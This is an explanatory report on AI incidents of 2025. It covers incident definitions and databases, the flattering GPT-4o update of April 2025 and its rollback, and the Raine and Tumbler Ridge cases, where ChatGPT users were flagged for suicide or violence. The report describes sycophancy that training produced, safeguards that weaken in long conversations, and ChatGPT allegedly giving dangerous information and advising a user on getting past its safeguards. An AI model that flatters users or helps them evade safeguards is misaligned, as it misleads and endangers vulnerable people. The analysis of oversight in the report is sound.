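# AI safety incidents of 2025 and the oversight gaps they show in deployed systems

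## What counts as an AI incident and how incidents are recorded

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to actual harm. Incidents can result from a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, a self-driving car failing to detect a cyclist, or a criminal cloning someone's voice to trick that person's mother. Researchers and public bodies collect records of such events to learn what went wrong and make it happen less often, much as aviation authorities investigate crashes.

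Several of the best-documented AI incidents of 2025 involved deployed systems, meaning systems used by customers, the public or an organisation rather than by engineers testing them. These systems include OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, xAI's chatbot Grok, Replit's coding tool, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, a gun-detection system at a Maryland school, and Waymo's driverless taxis. Studying these incidents largely involves studying oversight, which here means everything people do to notice and correct what an AI system does, from testing before release to reporting afterwards.

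### Incidents and hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its experts and member governments deliberated for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, before they agreed on wording. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the result. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems "directly or indirectly ..." at least one of these harms:

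- injury or other damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is a similar event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm but has not done so, which makes a near miss a hazard.

Some of Perset and Aranda's clarifications of the definition matter for the events of 2025. Health includes mental health, so a chatbot that deepens a user's delusions can cause an incident. Use includes deliberate misuse, so extortion carried out with an ordinary coding tool can also count. Hate speech and damage to a person's reputation count as violations of rights, and financial loss counts as harm to property. The OECD classes deaths and comparably grave harm as serious incidents, and Perset and Aranda note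 that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, uses a looser definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. The editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. To judge the system's part, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They normally leave out failures inside a laboratory, demonstrations of attacks that nobody has carried out, and routine outages.

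The database includes near misses only if something outside the system prevented the harm. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually does not count. The rule is sensible for an archive of failures, but it means the database mostly omits cases where a built-in safeguard worked, so nobody can use it to work out how often safeguards succeed.

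Definitions differ mainly because people write them for different purposes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main ones and found that archives tend to define incidents broadly, while legislators limit them to narrow categories of serious harm, since a legal definition decides who must report what. They also note that no definition has settled how to count repeats. The database has one record (number 1300) for Waymo vehicles that passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and one (number 1329) for the sexualised images of real people that Grok produced around the turn of 2026, at a rate that one estimate put at 6,700 an hour. Someone else could reasonably have counted 19 incidents in the first case and many thousands in the second.

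### Five stages of oversight

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. Its oversight of the chatbot has five stages.

| Stage | What people do | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Try the system on likely and awkward cases | Staff put several hundred questions to the chatbot and fix the bad answers |
| Monitoring in use | Observe inputs, outputs or actions, with software or by eye | Software flags a conversation in which a customer mentions having taken 20 tablets |
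| Escalation | Pass the warning to someone who has the authority to act | The flag reaches the duty pharmacist within minutes |
| Intervention | Stop, correct or withdraw the system, or help the person at risk | The pharmacist phones the customer and switches off the chatbot's answers about doses |
| Outside reporting | Tell a regulator, the police or the public | The chain informs the medicines regulator |

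A failure at one stage can undo good work at the others. For example, if software correctly flags a problem on Saturday night but nobody reads the flag until Monday, the early detection doesn't help. The cases below are classified by the stage at which oversight failed and by who noticed.

Companies automate monitoring more than any other stage, typically with a classifier, a program that scores how likely a message or action is to belong to a category such as self-harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe a common layered arrangement in which fast classifiers screen messages as they pass, slower and more thorough ones recheck whatever the first layer flagged, and periodic log reviews pick up patterns that both missed. The weak point is the volume of alerts, because a person must decide whether each one is real or a false positive (a warning about something harmless), and more sensitive software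 produces more alerts.

Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Those were mostly technical faults of the sort that software should be good at detecting. Harm to a user's state of mind, or to somebody who has never used the product, is likely to be harder to detect automatically.

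### Who keeps the records

Three collections come up again and again in discussions of AI incidents, and they work quite differently.

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document to the AI Incident Database, whose editors call each submission a report. These human editors decide whether it describes a new event, which gets its own number, or belongs to an event already on file. For example, a lawsuit filed a year after a death is added to the existing record of that death. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses the database as its main source on incidents. According to the survey, human editing produces better records but slows additions and tilts coverage towards English-language media and prominent events.

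The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. A small language model discards events unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The same procedure then runs on each article, and the monitor uses the most common label. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. This is a problem for stories that return months later as lawsuits.

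This method produces far more entries. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,857 incidents and hazards, whereas the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached only 1,618 at the end of July. The method also makes mistakes that a careful editor would probably catch. On 6 November the monitor listed a case in Singapore in which a safety operator had to step in because an autonomous vehicle failed to stop properly for a schoolgirl at a crossing. The vehicle did not hit her, and the OECD defines a near miss as a hazard, but the model labelled the event an incident.

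The third collection, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports and classifies each incident by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The causal labels show whether people or the AI system caused the harm, and whether it was intended. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat the trends as indicative.

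### The counts

The news site Cybernews reviewed every 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database and counted 346 incidents, according to TechRound. Of these, 179 involved deepfakes, which are fake audio, images or video made with AI. Fraud accounted for 132 incidents, 107 of which also involved deepfakes. Violent or unsafe content, including dangerous chatbot advice about self-harm, accounted for 37.

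Stanford HAI gives 362 for the same year from the same database. The totals differ because the editors keep adding records for past years, so the count depends on when it is taken. The figure for 2024 was 233, up 56.4 per cent from 2023 according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Booth (2026), in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported growth of 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, which more than doubles the total over the two years.

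The growth was uneven. Using the MIT classification, Booth found that reports of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Reports of harm from people's interactions with AI systems, including chatbot-induced delusions, also rose in 2025. Reports fell for discrimination and for AI-generated misinformation, which the MIT classification separates from deliberate disinformation campaigns.

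In the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or robust enough shrank. The total grew so fast that the number of these technical failures may still have risen, so the figures don't show that they became rarer.

### Why the counts are neither a rate nor a census

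Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of how much AI is used. The AI Incident Database draws a contrast with aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody has a comparable measure of use across all the AI products in these records, so comparisons between products mean very little. In the Cybernews count, ChatGPT appeared in 35 cases, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. If ChatGPT had a little over three times as many users as each of the others, those numbers would be consistent with equal safety. Even the direction of the trend depends on what incidents are measured against. The OECD notes on the front page of its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

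A complete count of AI incidents would have to include events that journalists never hear of. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that all the world's reporting covers "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented in the record, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented.

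Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described 148 records added to the database between May and July 2026, including one of a wrongful arrest in 2021. A noticeable cluster came from Kosovo, because Atherton had seen manipulated election videos there and searched the local press for earlier ones. A chart of new records by country or by month would have shown a surge in Kosovo that resulted largely from one editor's research.

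The counts establish only that harm from deployed AI systems happens often enough, and in enough forms, to fill several archives, and that a large share of the recorded incidents involve fraud.

### The choice of cases

Each case below had to involve a system in real use and have public documents, such as a company's own account, a court filing or a regulator's file, detailed enough to reconstruct events step by step. The cases also had to differ in where oversight failed, since several examples of the same failure would teach less.

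The cases are not a representative sample. Deepfakes figure in just over half of the incidents in the 2025 count, yet none of the cases is a deepfake scam. Such scams can usually be traced no further than the victim. Most of the records that Cybernews examined name no tool, and Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Nobody can ask what a company's monitoring detected without knowing that its model produced the cloned voice. The need for good documentation also skews the selection towards large American companies and events that somebody noticed.

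The documents also differ in reliability. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations. A company's post-mortem is usually reliable about what the company did, but it can be self-protective about who was responsible, as Atherton and McGregor warn of institutional sources generally. A regulator's finding is more reliable than either, but an open investigation is not a finding. These differences matter most when a chatbot user has died, because such records do not always establish causality, as Atherton (2025) wrote in *AI Incident Roundup*, and some of the cases are still before the courts.

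## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users got by default. Four days later it began withdrawing that version because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

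On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the update, what each check found and why managers released it anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, fills gaps in the company's account and is hard to reconcile with it in places.

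### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and said little about it. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April mentions memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Users complained almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses, and that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea "has potential". Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarises a Bloomberg report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and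 urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI staff spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. This is the fastest repair because it needs no retraining, but it usually changes a model's behaviour less than retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the older model by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

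It is unclear whether the update injured anyone in those few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. But they describe a problem that ran through the spring and summer, and they do not attribute these cases to the April update. (The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, covered in the next section, concerns the same model family.) In the OECD's terms, the April update alone may have been only a hazard, but the longer run of flattering models looks much more like an incident.

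### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on good example answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model as much as the choice of signals does.

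The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was a reasonable addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said that the company had put too much weight in training on exchanges that users liked.

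Besides the ratings, the update included changes involving memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model more flattering.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The main signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. User ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9, as does a third signal that rewards answers suited to information the system has stored about the user. Each answer's reward is the weighted average of its three scores.

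| Invented training recipe | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Main signal 70%, user ratings 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Main signal 70%, memory signal 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Main signal 40%, user ratings 30%, memory signal 30% | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, so a team that tested the changes separately and checked only which answer scored higher would approve both. With both changes together, the flattering answer scores higher, and thousands of rounds of training then push the model towards flattery. A team that measured the gap between the scores would have seen a warning, because each change alone cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.30 to 0.09.

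OpenAI did not publish its real weights. The role of memory is also uncertain, because the company saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

Researchers had known about the general danger for years. One warned in 2021 of models that pursue human approval at the expense of everything else, and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Sharma and colleagues later found that models tend to abandon correct answers because their training rewards agreeable ones, according to the literature review in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

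### What the checks found

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that test mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, though their work was not yet part of the release process.

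The safety evaluations could block a launch. They focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. A flattered user isn't malicious and often asks nothing that looks dangerous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the versions on the final shortlist had scored highest for intelligence and safety, so the evaluations evidently found no serious problem.

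OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. This was weaker evidence of quality than it seemed, because OpenAI had partly trained the model to win users' approval, which the A/B test also measured. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well on it.

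Only the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", found the fault. Experienced staff talk to each new model for a while and judge how it behaves. Some of them reported that the new version felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, managers could have learned much more than that the model felt "off".

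OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because a few experts disliked it. It released the update because of the A/B test results, and a week later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). That is fair, but the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers may well have doubts about good updates too, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. A sycophancy test would have given managers a number to compare with the other results, rather than a vague impression. Even without one, they could have delayed a routine update for a week or two with little harm.

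### Whether the quick rollback shows oversight working

Oversight arguably worked in this case. No company can foresee every fault, so it also needs to notice problems quickly and be able to reverse them. OpenAI began rolling back the update four days after its release began, and publicly explained what went wrong within another week. Willison compared the explanation to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Few of the organisations in the later cases moved as fast or disclosed as much.

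Users found the fault after OpenAI's tests had missed it or the company had overruled the test results. OpenAI was monitoring the update that weekend, but user feedback was part of what it monitored, and complaints had started right away. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

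Automated monitoring can detect some problems earlier. In a smaller incident, OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring software had detected a rise in content flags. The software could do this because it already had categories for that content, but it had none for flattery in April.

I find the reply more convincing, mainly because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI described this late-March version, known internally as GG, as more balanced, and by comparison it probably was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. He had been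 receiving odd emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. GPT-4o nevertheless remained the default model until August.

OpenAI caught the version so absurd that users mocked it within days, but left a milder one in place for months. The milder version may well have been more harmful, because people had far longer to come to trust it.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

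In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, explain known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI's promise on sycophancy led to a substantial change in how it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. Experts had told *Fortune* (2025) that small fixes would not be enough and that developers would have to change how they train models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040.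 In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

Those are large improvements, but they come with a caveat. A model trained to lower a sycophancy score may learn to flatter in ways that the scoring software misses. Independent measures would help, and researchers have produced plenty, although they measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three of them:

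- SycEval challenges a model's answers and counts how often it drops a correct answer for a wrong one.
- A test by Perez and colleagues counts how often a model echoes the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology.
- ELEPHANT measures how far a model goes to protect the user's self-image.

ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring the behavior seen in April 2025. A model could stick to the correct answer on every arithmetic question and still call a hopeless business plan brilliant. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five working definitions of sycophancy in the research and found that researchers were not evaluating how people perceive it, a weakness these measures share.

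Other results suggest that the problem persists. Anthropic used a classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and found it in 9 per cent of them (quoted in Willison). The figure was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Gubailovsky (2026) reported in the Russian magazine TechInsider that Stanford researchers had examined known weaknesses of language models. They found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but that sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

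OpenAI's commercial incentives have not changed much. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) says that these users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. This could matter for sycophancy because a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The April update, HH, had won its A/B test partly because it brought people back every day.

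OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. The company now publishes notes on quite small changes, such as one in March 2026 that reduced teasing phrases at the end of answers. Two notes from June 2025 list limitations, but the short notes on style changes in 2026 do not. In May 2026 a research lead at the company said that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced sycophancy, according to *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. The official note mentions only style and quality. OpenAI evidently still pays attention to sycophancy but doesn't always publish the results. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the default models introduced that August, has results for emotional reliance but none specifically for sycophancy.

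The same report describes the best available test of OpenAI's promise to block launches. In May 2025 the company said it would act on warning signs "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In August 2026 its evidence conflicted in this way. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 per cent of the new GPT-5.6 Sol model's messages complied with safety policy, a statistically significant drop from 96.7 per cent for the model it was replacing. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

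OpenAI again had a warning from testing that conflicted with data from users, and it again followed the user data. This isn't a clear breach, because the simulations are deliberately harsh and the new model still did better than the version in use that May (85.2 per cent). OpenAI also disclosed the decline on the day of release, whereas in 2025 the public learned of the testers' doubts only after the rollback.

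## ChatGPT users flagged for suicide or violence: the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases

When OpenAI released the April 2025 update, its monitoring software had no category for flattery, but it had categories for self-harm and violence. Yet two of the most serious incidents connected with ChatGPT involved users the software had apparently flagged for those dangers. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose account OpenAI banned in June 2025, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

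OpenAI has confirmed that it detected Van Rootselaar's account and chose not to tell the police. Most of the public evidence about the warnings in the Raine case comes from a lawsuit that Raine's parents filed and OpenAI is contesting.

### The flags in the Raine case

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by his parents' law firm, Edelson PC, he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide by late autumn, and by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

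The lawyers allege that OpenAI's software scored every message and image in these conversations. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

A score above 90 per cent means that a message very probably concerns self-harm, not that the writer is 90 per cent likely to attempt suicide. A single high score might come from a novelist or a worried friend, but those explanations are much less plausible when the weekly count of high scores rises for four months.

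According to Raine's family, the flags had no effect. No software ended a conversation, and ChatGPT sometimes replied with dangerous information. Raine's parents learned what he had been writing only when they searched his devices after his death. Their lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and argue that OpenAI could have blocked these conversations too. The comparison is not quite fair, because cutting off a suicidal teenager in the middle of the night might endanger them, a risk that doesn't arise with refusing to reproduce a book. But ChatGPT could have kept talking while withholding the dangerous information, which OpenAI says it has trained its models to do since early 2023.

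All these figures are allegations. The parents have their son's conversations, so they can count messages directly. But their lawyers plead everything outside the family's own experience, including what OpenAI's systems recorded, "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove firsthand. OpenAI offers its Moderation API, a classifier service, to outside developers, so somebody could have produced such scores from the logs after Raine's death. Court evidence would have to show which scores OpenAI's live system held at the time and whether any employee saw them.

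The lawyers also allege that the last photograph Raine sent, hours before his mother found him, scored 0 per cent for self-harm although it showed what he was about to do. If so, the classifier missed the most urgent warning. A system that added up the flags from previous months would not have depended on that one score.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness that fits their account. The company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers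 sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

Testing before release may have hidden the problem. Edelson PC points to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, which suggests that the company had tested GPT-4o, the model Raine used, with single questions. Single questions don't resemble the conversations of someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day. GPT-4o passed 100 per cent of the single-question tests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later used conversations of several turns. The later tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

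The lawyers allege that OpenAI had also relaxed ChatGPT's rules. They write that until May 2024, the company told ChatGPT to refuse outright when users raised self-harm, and that it then told the model to stay in the conversation and give users space to feel heard. In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care instead. The family sees these changes as a way to keep people talking. The first change may also have been meant kindly, since a flat refusal may leave a distressed person feeling rejected.

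Even an accurate warning about Raine would probably not have reached anybody who could help. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others. For self-harm, software blocked some replies and the model recommended professional help. OpenAI did not refer these cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. In the terms used for the pharmacy's chatbot, OpenAI had monitoring and weak intervention, but apparently no escalation.

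### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. The company argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats shows that the chatbot did not cause his death. It added that he had told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

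OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use by getting round its safeguards, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Whatever its legal merit, this argument is a poor defence of the safeguards, because they are meant to protect people who may want to harm themselves and who therefore have a motive to get round them.

The figure of 100 is compatible with the 377 flags the family cites and with OpenAI's own description of a chatbot that gives good advice early and bad advice later. It also suggests that ChatGPT recognised the danger more than 100 times, and that its main response each time was a recommendation Raine could ignore.

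OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation. A boy who had been thinking about suicide for years might have died without ChatGPT, and counting flags or hotline suggestions can't show whether he would have. The company says the family's first complaint quoted the chats selectively. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

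### The account at Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the warning did reach human reviewers. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025, and reviewers then had to decide whether the user had violated the company's policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

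OpenAI tries to detect banned users who open new accounts, but it found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. The ban may therefore have made oversight worse, because she moved from an account that OpenAI knew was worrying and could watch to one that nobody had connected with her.

According to police, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) relays this account from a Guardian report.

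The province's lawsuit also alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement. If the allegation is true, the reviewers did their job and the company's leaders failed to act on their recommendation, much as managers had set aside the testers' doubts about the April update.

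OpenAI has since defended ChatGPT's own behaviour. ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting past its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively here too.

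Those 1,800 refusals are good evidence that the model's safeguards often worked. But it is unusual for a chatbot to have to refuse one person that many times, and a system that counted refusals might have detected the pattern. OpenAI also told the court that she had complained about ChatGPT's newer updates, in a dispute over changes made in autumn 2025, so she was evidently still using it months after the ban.

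### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI published a fuller description of its process two months after O'Leary's letter, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Software looks for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, and lists of blocked terms or known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a more detailed review. A serious violation normally leads to a ban.
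3. If the case suggests serious harm in the real world, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

The wording of the last step is close to the June 2025 threshold, but different evidence can now satisfy it. People planning violence do not necessarily tell a chatbot the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI can report a user who has not discussed all three. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account under the new protocol.

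She also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, which would be before the shooting. If the more flexible criteria were already in force by 10 February, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have caught this one. She promised better detection of returning users, periodic checks of the software's thresholds and direct contacts with Canadian police, but did not promise to reopen old cases.

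Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. It would have given the police eight months to act, but they would first have had to identify the user, judge the threat and find lawful grounds to intervene, possibly based on conversations that named no target.

### An illustration of false positives

A calculation with illustrative figures, not OpenAI's own, helps explain the company's caution. Suppose that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and that one in a million, or 800 people, are dangerous. Suppose also that the software detects 90 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else, and that reviewers then pass on 90 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

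| Illustrative weekly figures | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | About 800 million |
| Users whom the software flags | 720 | About 800,000 |
| Users whom reviewers pass on | 648 | About 8,000 |

The software wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand, but there are so many harmless users that only about one warning in 1,100 is correct. If each warning took five minutes to review, checking them all would require nearly 1,700 full-time staff. Even after that review, about 12 out of 13 reports to the police would concern somebody harmless.

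Stricter software would produce fewer false warnings but miss more dangerous people. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless user in 100,000 and detected half of the dangerous ones, it would give 400 true warnings and about 8,000 false ones, and miss 400 dangerous people instead of 80. OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), comparing its software to a medical test for a rare disease. Even a highly accurate test of this kind may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

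The real process produces far fewer reports than the illustrative one. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or roughly 15 a week (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). This rate suggests that the threshold for referral is still high after the change, but it could also mean that truly dangerous users are rarer than one in a million or that the software misses most of them.

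The arithmetic is a strong argument against sending automated flags straight to the police, but a much weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. By then reviewers had read the material and OpenAI had found the violation serious enough to ban Van Rootselaar. That put her among the users banned over violence, a much smaller group than the 800,000 mostly harmless people in the calculation. To judge whether the company should have reported her, one would want to know how large that group is and how many of its members went on to hurt someone. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of bans.

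### Suicide warnings are far more common

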